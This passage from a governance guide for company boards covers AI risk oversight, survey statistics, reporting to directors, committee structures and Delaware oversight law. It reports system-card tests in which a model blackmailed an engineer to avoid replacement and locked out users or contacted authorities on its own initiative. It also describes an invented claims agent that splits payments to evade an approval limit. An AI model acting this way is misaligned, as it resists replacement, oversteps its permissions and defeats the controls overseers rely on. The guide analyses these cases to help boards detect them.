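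A board could test any note of this kind by asking which recommendations would be different if the Accord had never been signed. For the invented insurer, one might be to ask its vendor for an outside assessor's report on the safeguards of the model inside the claims agent, if developers do hire such assessors. Clear responsibilities, good controls and an attentive board were sensible before September and still are. None of them would do much about a superintelligent system that its own developer couldn't control, and a director shouldn't leave a briefing on the Accord thinking that a new policy has dealt with that risk.

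Other assurance firms with equally plain interests have also written about the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain from the stricter rules that Desai wants. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules, saying that careless competitors undercut careful ones. Both are arguing for their own business, but anyone can check the gap that Desai describes by reading the Accord. In the trade press, Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers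 should too* (2026) also notes that the Accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding, though self-policing by AI firms doesn't imply that employers should do the same, as the headline claims.

### Does discussing AI raise returns?

Protiviti's best-known finding is that 63% of companies with high returns on AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. Protiviti announced it by saying that boards with AI as a standing item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns on investment". A director could easily take this as a reason to put AI on every agenda.

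The headline percentages show how many respondents at each level of returns have boards that discuss AI at every meeting. A director deciding on an agenda would want to know how many of the boards that always discuss AI report high returns, which can be estimated from the report. Of the 772 respondents, about 18% (139) reported high returns, 27% (208) moderate ones and 55% (425) low ones. AI was on every agenda for 63%, 29% and 13% of these groups, or about 88, 60 and 55 boards. So about 43% of the roughly 203 boards that always discuss AI reported high returns (88), compared with 9% of the other 569 (51). The link is strong, and Protiviti's line is true as a description, but most of the boards that always discuss AI did not report high returns.

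The discussion may not cause the returns. Causation could easily run the other way, because a project that makes money gets a bigger budget, and bigger budgets go to the board. The low-return group also includes every company that chose "still early days", which was 29% of the sample. A company that started its first pilot in September had no returns by December and perhaps little to discuss. Protiviti makes a similar inference elsewhere in the same report, where it finds that companies with high returns are more confident about AI and presumes that success produced the confidence.

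Companies also differ in ways, such as industry, that could affect both how often they discuss AI and how high their returns are. Suppose that 60 of 100 software companies discuss AI at every meeting and 40 have high returns. If the two are unrelated, 24 companies have both. Suppose also that 10 of 100 furniture makers discuss AI at every meeting, 10 have high returns and 1 has both. In the two industries combined, 25 of the 50 companies with high returns discuss AI at every meeting (50%), compared with 45 of the other 150 (30%). That is a gap of 20 percentage points, even though discussing AI made no difference to returns in either industry.

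Something like this is probably happening in the real survey. AI was on the agenda at every meeting at 55% of technology, media and telecommunications companies, 33% of financial companies and four in ten large organisations. But industry can't be the whole explanation. Even if every company with high returns were in technology, we would expect about 55% of them to discuss AI at every meeting, but 63% did.

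The returns are opinions, because Protiviti asked for each respondent's "perception" of the return on AI. The same person also answered the question about the agenda. More than half of the respondents were independent directors, who mostly know about returns from what management tells them at meetings, so frequent upbeat presentations could raise the reported return without raising the real one. General enthusiasm could have the same effect. However, companies that rated themselves most advanced in AI were also far more likely to name risk as a main obstacle (56%, compared with 20% of beginners), which is some evidence against that explanation.

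Ideally, researchers would take several hundred companies that were about to introduce similar AI systems and have the boards of a randomly chosen half discuss AI at every meeting for two years. Accountants who didn't know which half a company was in would then measure costs and revenue. Few boards would agree to this. More realistically, researchers could follow companies from before they made AI a standing agenda item and compare them with companies of the same size, industry and AI spending that had not yet done so. They would have to check that the first group wasn't already improving faster. If a regulator required the discussion only at banks above a certain size, researchers could also compare banks just above the threshold with banks just below it.

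Even a proven effect on returns would be little evidence about safety. Among respondents with high returns, 8% put a governance framework first among the subjects their boards should cover, compared with 15% of those with low returns. Protiviti's explanation is that the high-return group already has one, which may be right. But a board could still discuss AI eight times a year and talk only about growth.

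Other firms' findings have similar problems. In Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, 28% of companies with strong board oversight of AI had fully integrated it into their operations, compared with 14% of the whole sample. Only 11% of the 950 leaders surveyed reported such oversight, so the 28% is based on about 100 companies. Wide use of AI may also lead to oversight, since a company that uses AI everywhere has more need of a policy on it. PwC used stock market data instead of opinions. S&P 500 companies that spent more than 0.5% of revenue on AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21% between 2022 and 2025, while those that spent less fell 2% short. This is better evidence, but companies already doing well have more money to spend on AI.

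### AI-literate boards and return on equity

A 2025 study from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research found that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers'. Return on equity is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company, both taken from its accounts. The study therefore avoids the biggest problem with Protiviti's survey, which is its reliance on directors' impressions.

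Directors who understand AI are in demand and can choose where to serve, and many will choose a company that is already thriving. Comparing a company with its peers removes some of the differences between them but not all, since a well-run company may be good at both choosing directors and making money.

Return on equity can also rise without any improvement in the business. Suppose a company makes $100 million on equity of $1 billion, a return of 10%. It borrows $400 million to buy back its own shares, which cuts its equity to $600 million. If the interest costs $20 million after tax, profit falls to $80 million, but the return rises to 13.3%. If companies with AI-literate boards also buy back more shares, part of the 10.9 points may come from the buybacks rather than from AI.

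The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. For a company with $1 billion in equity, 10.9 points is $109 million a year. A board of ten directors who each work 242 hours a year puts in 2,420 hours, so their knowledge of AI would have to earn about $45,000 for every hour they work, including the hours they spend on pay and audit. One very good decision could be worth $109 million, but the average board seems unlikely to make one every year.

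A better test would be to study companies whose boards gain or lose AI expertise for reasons unrelated to performance, such as a director's sudden death. If returns reliably fell after such a loss, compared with similar companies that lost a director without AI expertise, the case that this expertise raises returns would be much stronger. The MIT figure isn't a good reason to expect another 10.9 points from adding a director who understands AI, but doing so may still be a good idea because that person could ask better questions about risk.

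### A sales page and a system card

Vendors' claims need a different check, because the developer of the underlying model has often published a second, less flattering description of it. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and has since replaced with newer models, is a clear example. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic called it the world's best coding model and reported that a customer had left it to work alone on a software project for seven hours. The seven-hour run was a strong selling point for companies that want an agent to do long tasks without supervision.

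The system card Anthropic published with the model describes how the model behaved when researchers tried to provoke it. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. In other tests, researchers gave the model access to a command line, told it to take initiative, and let it discover serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police.

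The 84% comes from a test that researchers designed to leave the model few options other than blackmail, so a buyer shouldn't take it as a forecast. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour wasn't a major new risk. But an insurer planning to give an agent access to email and customer records would learn from the card, and not from the seven-hour project, that instructions to "take initiative" need care. It could then write different ones.

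The announcement did include one finding about alignment. Anthropic reported that its new models were 65% less likely than an earlier one to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invite them. This is useful, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how often the behaviour still happens. A fall from 20% of tasks to 7% is a 65% reduction, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.35%. At those rates, a model handling 100,000 claims a year for an insurer would still use shortcuts on 7,000 of them in the first case and 350 in the second.

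System cards have weaknesses too. The developer chooses the tests, runs many of them and decides what to publish. The card also describes the model, while the insurer buys an agent built on that model with the vendor's own instructions and tools. Even so, a developer that reports blackmail by its own product is publishing something against its commercial interest, which vendors rarely do on a sales page.

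### Checks for any briefing

A director or executive can apply most of these in a few minutes, and the first is useful even when the speaker is a colleague.

1. Work out what the speaker would sell, or which project they would get to run, if everyone agreed with them. Then look for anything in the briefing that goes against that interest, and give it extra weight.
2. Follow each important number back to where it started. Four articles about one survey are one source.
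3. When a briefing links a practice to better results, ask who measured the results, which came first, and whether the companies differed in size or industry. Turn the percentages round if the figures allow it.
4. Ask for the actual rate behind any claim that a system is "safer" or "less likely" to do something.
5. For an outside assessment, Desai suggests asking who performed it, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. It is also worth asking who paid, and whether the assessor helped to build what it assessed.
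6. Get the name and version of the model inside the product, and have someone read the parts of its system card on deception, loopholes and unauthorised actions. Then ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the complete agent, with the tools and permissions that it will have at the company.
7. Note which risks are missing. If the briefing covers wrong outputs and data leaks but not misalignment or catastrophic harm, ask whether the speaker looked into those and found little to report, or never looked.

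## What management reports to the board

Directors who have learned to question outside briefings still depend on the company's staff to learn about its AI systems. Consultants and journalists rarely know what an AI agent did in one company's claims department last month. The people who do know work several levels below the board, and others edit their account before any director reads it.

### From an engineer's ticket to a board paper

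Suppose the invented insurer's claims agent has been running since 1 March. In mid-May, an engineer checking the payment log finds three claims that the agent settled in two payments, each below the $2,000 limit. She opens a ticket saying that the agent paid out $9,600 without the approval it needed, that the split looks like a way around the limit, and that she hasn't checked March or April.

The head of claims has one page to summarise this ticket and 40 others from the same month, and writes "three duplicate payments, now fixed". This is wrong because the insurer owed these customers the money, whereas a duplicate payment goes to a customer who has already been paid in full. The risk officer copies the entry into the risk register, where a loss of $9,600 ranks near the bottom, and merges it with other payment faults. The chief executive then tells the board that the agent is "performing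 in line with expectations". Nobody intended to deceive the directors, but they could not learn from this that the agent had evaded a limit.

The dollar amount stays in the reports longer than the description of what the agent did, because registers and budgets have a column for money. This is a particular problem for misalignment, because a misaligned action can cost as much as an honest mistake. The engineer's remark about March and April is also lost, although it may be the most useful sentence in the ticket for anyone deciding whether to keep the agent running.

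Several of these people have a reason to soften the news. The engineer's team may have connected the agent to the payment system. The head of claims wanted the company to use the agent. A company lawyer may prefer vague wording, because a court can order the company to hand over its board papers. The risk officer has the more respectable motive of sparing directors, who already get too much to read. Risk officers may also fail to recognise a serious problem. APRA (2026), Australia's financial regulator, examined large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that many risk and audit departments lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly AI agents.

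Drafts of internal reports rarely become public, so there is little direct evidence of softening. A case at Amazon may be an exception. After four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week, a senior vice president held a meeting to examine the causes. According to Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, a document prepared for the meeting at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the outages and says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI didn't cause it. If Amazon is right, the deletion may have corrected an error. The document was also for an operations meeting, not a board meeting. Still, anyone who saw only the final version wouldn't have known to ask whether AI-assisted changes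 were a factor.

In the survey by PwC and The Conference Board, 32% of 513 executives said management could make the board more effective by being more transparent about key risks or internal challenges. No other improvement was chosen more often. *GC Risk Index 2026* (Ciccarelli, 2026) reports a March survey of 147 senior company lawyers by Diligent's research arm. Only 21% were very confident that their board received the right mix of information on risk, and 29% were not very confident or not confident at all.

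Companies have no standard route for this information. In the same survey, the heads of risk and compliance both reported to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, at 27% of organisations, and to the chief executive or the board at 23%. Information about AI often goes through the people in charge of the technology. Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025) found that about half of companies gave their IT departments primary responsibility for AI, while fewer than one in ten gave it to the risk department. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance of AI* (2025) adds that boards have strong contact about AI with the chief executive and the executives responsible for technology.

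An easy remedy would be to attach the engineer's ticket to the board paper whenever an AI system has acted outside its permissions. This would add a page and let directors compare the original with the summary. Directors could also talk to the engineer, but only 17% of those surveyed by Corporate Board Member wanted more direct contact with employees at various levels.

### BCG's survey of chief executives and directors

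The chief executive's motives are harder to predict than those of the head of claims. For *Split Decisions* (2026), BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors in March 2026 about AI and about each other, all from companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. About 76% of the respondents represented private companies and 44% were in the US, so the results are weak evidence about the listed US companies that most other board surveys cover.

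More than half of the chief executives said boards needed to understand the gap between headlines about AI and reality. One wished that directors would "stop watching the fake business news". About 60% agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation, and nearly 40% said it lacked an informed view of how AI was changing the company's options for growth. About a third thought that their board overestimated what AI could replace. (A caption in BCG's press release puts this last figure at 63%, which contradicts the text beside it. Figures can go wrong on the way to a board even without anyone wanting to soften them.)

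The directors mostly wanted more enthusiasm. One wanted chief executives to "be more bullish on the transformational potential", and others wanted a clearer vision or more business cases. In the wishes that BCG published, neither group asked for better reporting of what AI had got wrong.

The 60% is probably somewhat too high, because BCG asked chief executives whether they agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation", and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. The figure also doesn't show who is right. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that some boards may be right to push and some chief executives may be slow. BCG doesn't report matching chief executives with directors of the same company, so the two groups may not be describing the same boards.

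BCG also reports that directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly, and suggests that knowing less makes directors more afraid of missing out. Among directors who were unsure of their knowledge, 40% said the pace was too slow, 40% called it inconsistent and 20% thought it was right. Morrison (2026), in *Survey Highlights Growing Disconnect Between CEOs & Boards on AI*, repeated the "too slow" figure to company secretaries and in-house lawyers.

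However, only 2% of the directors, about five people, called themselves uncertain. Five people would produce exactly these percentages if two chose "too slow", two chose "inconsistent" and one was satisfied, so the 40% seems to represent two directors. If two people in a random sample of five give an answer, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. BCG may also have relied on a larger group, since another 23% of directors said they were behind some of their peers but learning. But it doesn't report what that group or the confident directors thought about pace, so readers can't check how large the difference is.

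Even a link found among hundreds of uncertain directors wouldn't show that ignorance makes people impatient. Directors have little to learn from at a company that has barely started using AI, so they could be uncertain about AI and also right that their company is slow. BCG could test its explanation by giving a good AI course to a randomly chosen half of a group of directors and checking whether they became less impatient than the rest.

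BCG found that chief executives estimated that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting targets for returns on AI, while directors put it at 27%. And 47% of chief executives said that they personally made their company's strategic decisions on AI. A chief executive who makes these decisions and is judged on the returns would be reporting faults in their own project to the people who evaluate them, which is a reason to understate the risks. But a chief executive who thinks the board is rushing has the opposite incentive, because a frightening risk report can slow the board down. A director who gets an unusually calm or alarming paper on AI should therefore ask what the chief executive wants the board to decide.

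### How often boards hear about AI, and in what form

Most boards now discuss AI, but often irregularly. Protiviti found that 26% of boards discuss it at every meeting. In Deloitte's survey from early 2025, 59% of 56 public companies said AI came up at board or committee meetings as needed.

Few boards have told management what to measure. In NACD's 2025 survey, 62% of respondents said their board had set aside time for a full discussion of AI, but only 6% (nine of 146) said it had established metrics for management's reports, and 23% said it had audited where the company was using AI. Metrics were somewhat more common at private companies, at 15% (ten of 65), according to NACD (2025). A board that hasn't chosen any metrics may still receive some, since management can pick its own, but management can then drop a measure when it starts to look bad.

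In a Deloitte survey of 50 companies, 88% said their boards or committees regularly received updates on AI strategy, and 56% said they received information on AI risks. Only 18% said they received an inventory of the AI in use, and 8% (four companies) said they received figures on performance, such as progress towards financial and operational goals. The survey is small and almost two years old, and reporting has probably improved since.

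Newer NACD figures show growing interest in AI. In June 2026, 65% of 132 respondents on public company boards listed AI among the top issues for the next quarter, up from 27% in early 2025 (Sikora, 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). Sikora links the latest concern to Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos, a model that specialises in finding security flaws in software. One director named "Mythos and AI-driven threats" as a worry. This is good evidence that news of a frontier model's dangerous abilities can reach the boards of companies that didn't build it. But directors were naming issues for a future agenda, so the survey doesn't show that any board changed a decision.

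Reports to boards don't seem to have improved automatically. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need, and directors wanted reports that look further ahead. NACD's public summary doesn't update the 6% figure for AI metrics.

An AI agent also keeps working between board meetings. Corporate Board Member and Diligent found that 37% of directors only sometimes receive real-time data on their company's operations between meetings, and 16% rarely or never do. These figures cover operations in general rather than AI. If the invented insurer's board meets eight times a year and the agent settles 18,000 claims a quarter, it will settle about 9,000 between meetings. Asked what would most improve their oversight of risk, 47% of directors chose more frequent and structured discussions by the full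 board, while 20% chose better reports from management. But more discussion wouldn't help much if management's reports leave out what the agent did.

Lawyers who work with boards think those boards are only moderately prepared for AI. In the November edition of Diligent's index, produced with the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Ciccarelli (2026) reports that about 200 general counsel and other legal leaders rated their board's readiness on AI at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and only 26% gave a 4 or 5. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*, notes that many chose the midpoint, which is also a natural choice for someone who doesn't know. People who deal less with a board may also rate it lower. In PwC's survey, 71% of executives who attend every board meeting rated their board good or excellent, compared with 17% of those who rarely deal with it.

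The November survey is more reliable on the lawyers' own work. At 67% of organisations, the legal team reviews matters such as vendor terms and privacy before the company starts using an AI tool, but only 23% of legal teams regularly brief the board or senior leadership on AI risk.

### A model report on the claims agent

The invented insurer's management could put the following on one page after the agent's first three months. The figures are invented too.

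| Claims agent, 1 March to 31 May | Result | Level that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled without a person | 18,000 of 24,000 | None |
| Actions taken (messages, file changes, payments) | 212,000 | None |
| Attempts to act outside its permissions | 14, of which our systems blocked 11 | One unauthorised payment: staff switch off the agent's payments that day |
| Wrong decisions in a random sample of 600 settled claims | 18 (3%) | 5%: the payment limit falls from $2,000 to $500 |
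| Changes to the underlying model | One, on 20 April | Any change: staff double the sample for a month |
| Saving in handling costs | $1.1 million | None |

> The three attempts that succeeded involved claims for $2,900, $3,100 and $3,600. The agent paid each claim in two parts, which kept every payment under the limit. An engineer found this on 14 May and we switched off payments that afternoon. We switched them on again six days later, once the payment system could reject a second payment on the same claim. We have searched every payment since 1 March and found no other cases. All three came after the model changed, but the vendor can't yet explain them. The head of risk recommends a limit of $500 until the vendor can, while the head of claims recommends keeping the limit at $2,000. We ask the board to decide.

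The sample lets directors estimate how many mistakes nobody has found. An error rate of 3% would mean about 540 wrong decisions among the 18,000 claims, although with a sample of 600 the true number could easily be anywhere from 340 to 850. Suppose the agent paid too much in 13 of the 18 wrong decisions in the sample, by an average of $400. Since the sample covers one claim in 30, the insurer has probably overpaid by about $156,000 in total, which is about 14% of the $1.1 million saving. If the agent paid too little in the other five, about 150 customers may have been underpaid without knowing it.

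But random samples are bad at finding rare events. With three split claims among 18,000, a sample of 600 has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the insurer also needs to search every payment automatically for known tricks. APRA makes a related criticism of the companies it examined, which relied on samples and occasional checks even though AI models can change over time. Few monitored their models continuously.

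The 11 blocked attempts cost nothing, so a report on losses would leave them out, but they may be the insurer's best early warning of misalignment. Some will turn out to be harmless, such as the agent trying to open a folder that somebody had moved. A person can read and sort all 14 records in an afternoon, which is impossible with 212,000 actions.

Management and the board should agree on the trigger levels before the launch, when nobody has poor results to defend. Staff can then switch off payments without waiting weeks for the next board meeting. APRA expects boards to oversee AI with "clearly defined triggers" that allow timely action when a system doesn't work as expected. It also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and didn't sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

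This report counts only what the insurer's systems recorded, so it would miss an agent that had found a way to act without leaving a record. It also doesn't cover catastrophic risk, which depends on what the developer's models can do for anyone who uses them. For the board to learn about that risk, someone would have to read the new model's system card and tell the board about anything alarming in it.

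Management could also describe the same three months like this:

> The claims agent has had an excellent first quarter. It now settles 75% of eligible claims without human involvement, has cut the average wait from nine days to two and has saved $1.1 million. We propose to raise its payment limit to $5,000 from September.

Every figure here is consistent with the longer report. But a board that saw only this version would have little reason to refuse the higher limit or to ask whether the agent had stayed within the old one.

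## Who on the board oversees AI risk, and what the law requires

Directors whose job includes overseeing AI risk are more likely to notice what an optimistic report leaves out. The full board can do this work itself, assign it to the audit committee or to a risk or technology committee, or rely mostly on a committee of managers. Large US companies that name a board committee for AI usually name the audit committee, which already checks the accounts and often oversees cybersecurity.

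### How many boards use each arrangement

Most counts of how boards oversee AI risk come from proxy statements, which US companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Niemann (2025), of EY, reviewed the proxy statements of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest US companies by revenue. Wenger (2026) did the same for the S&P 100, an index of large listed companies, in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. NACD instead asked its survey respondents what their boards had done. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) counts technology committees whether or not they deal with AI.

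| Study | Companies | Arrangement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemann | Fortune 100, 2025 | At least one committee oversees AI | About 40% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | A committee oversees AI | 34% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | The full board oversees AI | 20% |
| NACD | 146 respondents, 2025 | AI is in committee charters | 27% |
| NACD | 146 respondents, 2025 | The board set up a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% |
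| EY | S&P 500, 2026 | The board has a technology committee | 17% |

The share of Fortune 100 companies that assign AI oversight to a board committee was 11% in 2024, so these numbers go out of date quickly. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) puts the share at nearly half. The law firm gives no source, and may have confused this figure with a different result in EY's review, where 48% of companies mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight of risk. A board can oversee AI risk without assigning it to a committee.

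The disclosed and self-reported figures differ partly because they describe different companies. NACD's respondents come from public companies of many sizes, and smaller boards have fewer committees to choose from. The questions also differ. If a company tells shareholders that its audit committee oversees AI but doesn't change the committee's charter, EY would count it and NACD would not. A board that set up a technology committee in 2015 and gave it oversight of AI last year could truthfully tell NACD that it hadn't set up a committee to oversee AI.

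Companies can mostly choose whether to disclose how their boards oversee AI, so counts from filings can be too low. The 46% of S&P 100 companies that disclosed no board oversight of AI probably include many whose boards discuss it regularly. Counts from surveys can be too high, because directors who care about AI are more likely to respond.

### What speaks for each arrangement

When the full board oversees AI, the directors who approve the strategy also hear about its risks. All directors share legal responsibility anyway. But a board that meets eight times a year can rarely spend an hour on a single incident, such as why an AI claims agent split three payments.

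Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, combines the two approaches. According to its 2025 proxy statement, which Wenger quotes, the full board keeps "primary oversight" of AI but delegates parts of it to three committees. The audit committee discusses AI in finance and accounting, a second committee covers AI in classified programmes, and the governance committee oversees a plan that includes ethics training for AI developers. Directors who know the setting therefore oversee each use of AI. But if several departments share a faulty model, each committee could hear about only a small problem, and someone would have to recognise that the problems are connected.

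Audit committee members are used to asking whether a control works, and they can send the internal auditor to find out. At the invented insurer, an audit committee would probably handle the split payments well, because a payment limit that an agent can evade is a failed control. It would be less likely to ask what else the agent might evade. Audit committees are also busy. In EY's review, 78% of companies assigned them cybersecurity oversight, and EY had already described their workload as increasingly heavy in 2024.

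Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, reports that 21% of the 80 companies EY reviewed named the audit committee as overseeing AI, about half of those that named any committee. Niemann found that companies tended to describe the AI work of other committees, such as technology or governance committees, more fully and were more likely to include it in those committees' charters. This may be because boards give AI to the audit committee by default and to another committee after some thought. Companies that depend heavily on AI may also both choose a specialist committee and describe its work at length.

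Risk committees are common in finance and would suit the insurer. Their members regularly compare different kinds of risk, and the chief risk officer normally reports to them. But they may not discuss AI with that officer. In the Deloitte survey published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, only 12% of respondents said their boards talked to the chief risk officer about AI, compared with 72% for the heads of information and technology. A risk committee also works from the risk register, so it may never discuss a misaligned action that cost only $9,600.

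A technology committee has time for detail and usually attracts directors who understand the technology. Citigroup's committee reviews AI trends that may affect strategy and "information from management" on the bank's policies and practices for generative AI, according to its 2025 proxy statement. The committee therefore oversees both what Citigroup might gain from AI and how the bank controls it. Directors with both roles may find it hard to recommend stopping an AI project they have spent a year supporting. The rest of the board may also stop paying attention once a specialist committee exists. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) recommends clear charters to limit overlap between committees. Such charters would also show which subjects no committee covers.

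Meta uses another kind of committee, its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, to oversee AI "development and implementation, and related risk exposures" alongside content and the well-being of young users. That wording is broad enough to include misalignment and catastrophic harm, but it doesn't require anyone to report on either. The same is true of the passages from Citigroup and Lockheed Martin.

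Managers can also form their own AI committee that reports upward. Fortune's *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags* cites a survey by Sedgwick, a claims administration company, in which 70% of Fortune 500 executives said their company had an AI risk committee, though only 14% called their company fully ready for AI. Such a committee can meet the day after an incident, and its members include people who know how the system works, but also people whose own projects it might have to stop.

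Managers don't always agree on who is in charge of AI. In *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, Gerut (2026) reports a survey of 108 executives and directors by Pearl Meyer, a pay and leadership consultancy. Among directors, 90% said leading AI was the job of top executives and the people who report to them. Executives were split on who was accountable for AI strategy: 32% said the top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the top, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. Pearl Meyer's Peter Thies thinks executives worry less about ownership because AI touches so many departments. Unclear ownership may be fine for strategy, but somebody has to be able to switch off an AI agent that gets around a payment limit.

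Whichever committee the insurer chooses, two sentences in its charter could do more than the choice itself:

> Management reports to the committee within five working days whenever an AI system acts outside its permissions, whatever the amount involved. The committee reviews an AI system's limits before management increases them and after any change to the underlying model.

The first sentence would bring the engineer's ticket to the directors in May, even though the loss was small. The second would require them to look at the $2,000 limit after the model changed on 20 April. A charter that only assigns "oversight of AI" would not make either of these happen.

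### What counts as AI expertise

Directors assigned to oversee AI risk also need to understand what they read about it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. The share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51% over the same period. These figures depend on what companies choose to write about their directors, so someone who built machine-learning systems 20 years ago may not be counted if the biography leaves it out.

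EY gives a higher figure for 2026. Companies cited AI experience for 5% of S&P 500 directors, and 37% of companies cited it for at least one. That is about 260 of roughly 5,200 directors, or about 1.4 at each of those 185 companies. Among the Fortune 100, Niemann found that this experience ranged from developing AI software to just earning a certificate in AI ethics, and that most companies that had added AI to a biography did so for someone already on the board. Some of those directors had presumably learned something new, but for others the company may just have described an old job differently.

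The finding that 44% of Fortune 100 companies mention AI among director qualifications is an even looser measure, because it includes companies that only say they want the skill. According to Morrison, 35% had a director with AI expertise and 15% listed it as a skill they sought, and some companies did both.

*AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (Kervin, 2026) cites a paper from IVADO, a Montreal AI research group, which found that 6% of directors in the TSX 60, an index of large Canadian companies, met the researchers' criteria for AI literacy. Because the researchers set the criteria, a company could not meet them just by mentioning AI in a director's biography. Fasken (2026), a law firm, counted companies rather than directors and found that 20% of those it surveyed had directors with specific AI knowledge. Only 4% had an officer whose title or job description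 mentioned AI.

Other surveys ask for respondents' opinions without defining expertise. Of 130 executives surveyed by The Conference Board, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI and 25% said it had low fluency or none. PwC's 2026 survey asked directors to choose up to three skills that the board as a whole should improve, and 71% chose AI. In the same survey, 27% rated specialised expertise very important in a board candidate, but that question covered any specialism, with cybersecurity, AI and sustainability as examples. PwC sees a disconnect between the two answers, though a director who would rather train the whole board than recruit a specialist could sensibly give both.

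PwC has stronger evidence that boards neglect gaps in their own expertise. Among directors who wanted at least one colleague replaced, 39% cited a lack of expertise, up from 21% in 2025, and only 36% said their board considered missing skills when planning who would join next.

Recruiting directors who know AI would be slow in any case. *Board Composition* (2026) reports Spencer Stuart's finding that S&P 500 boards, which have 5,204 directors in total, appointed 364 new independent directors in 2026, the fewest since 2016. About 37% of the new directors were chief executives. If a quarter of the 364 had known AI well, boards would have gained 91 such directors, fewer than one for every five boards.

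It's also unclear whether any of these measures identifies useful directors. Someone who ran an AI start-up may know a lot about raising money but little about why an agent would split a payment. The insurer could learn more by giving each director the optimistic version of the claims agent's quarterly report and seeing who asks whether the agent stayed within its limit.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

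Ignorance of AI doesn't by itself make directors liable. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set the best-known standard for what directors must do about risk. That standard comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose shareholders blamed the directors for illegal payments to doctors. According to Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, directors can breach their duty either by utterly failing to put any reporting system in place or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have.

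Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Akin explains that the Delaware Supreme Court settled this in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which made the duty of oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they can't excuse disloyalty. A plaintiff who shows only that the board was careless about AI will therefore usually get nothing.

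*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first route more realistic. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders alleged that its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for managers to report problems. Blue Bell replied that its managers followed food safety regulations and updated the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the board itself needed a system for monitoring a risk that was "mission critical" to the company. Directors who leave such a risk entirely to a management committee could therefore be held liable, even if the managers are competent.

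Shareholders face a difficult procedure as well as a high standard. They sue in the company's name, and any damages go to the company. Since the board normally decides whether a company sues, shareholders must first ask it to sue, or show that asking would be futile because the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must show this with specific facts, before they can question anyone under oath. Their main source is the board papers and minutes they can demand from the company. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge in the Caremark case called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

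One such claim, against Boeing's directors, failed recently. After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's board overhauled its safety oversight and created an aerospace safety committee, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026). Shareholders sued over the board's oversight of safety, and their claim survived the first stage and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the directors had ignored "dozens" of red flags, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The court dismissed this second case on 13 August 2026.

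Nelles, Traps and colleagues describe the court's reasoning in the Boeing case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. Boeing's board papers contained detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, along with management's responses. The shareholders treated the number of reports as a warning in itself, but the judge accepted Boeing's reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The court called the warnings yellow flags at most, because some concerned general operating risks and others had too little connection with the door plug. It also refused to second-guess production targets that the board had set in good faith. Nelles and colleagues work for the firm that represents Boeing, so they have a reason to read the ruling broadly, but Skadden and Wachtell Lipton also stress the court's respect for directors' good-faith decisions.

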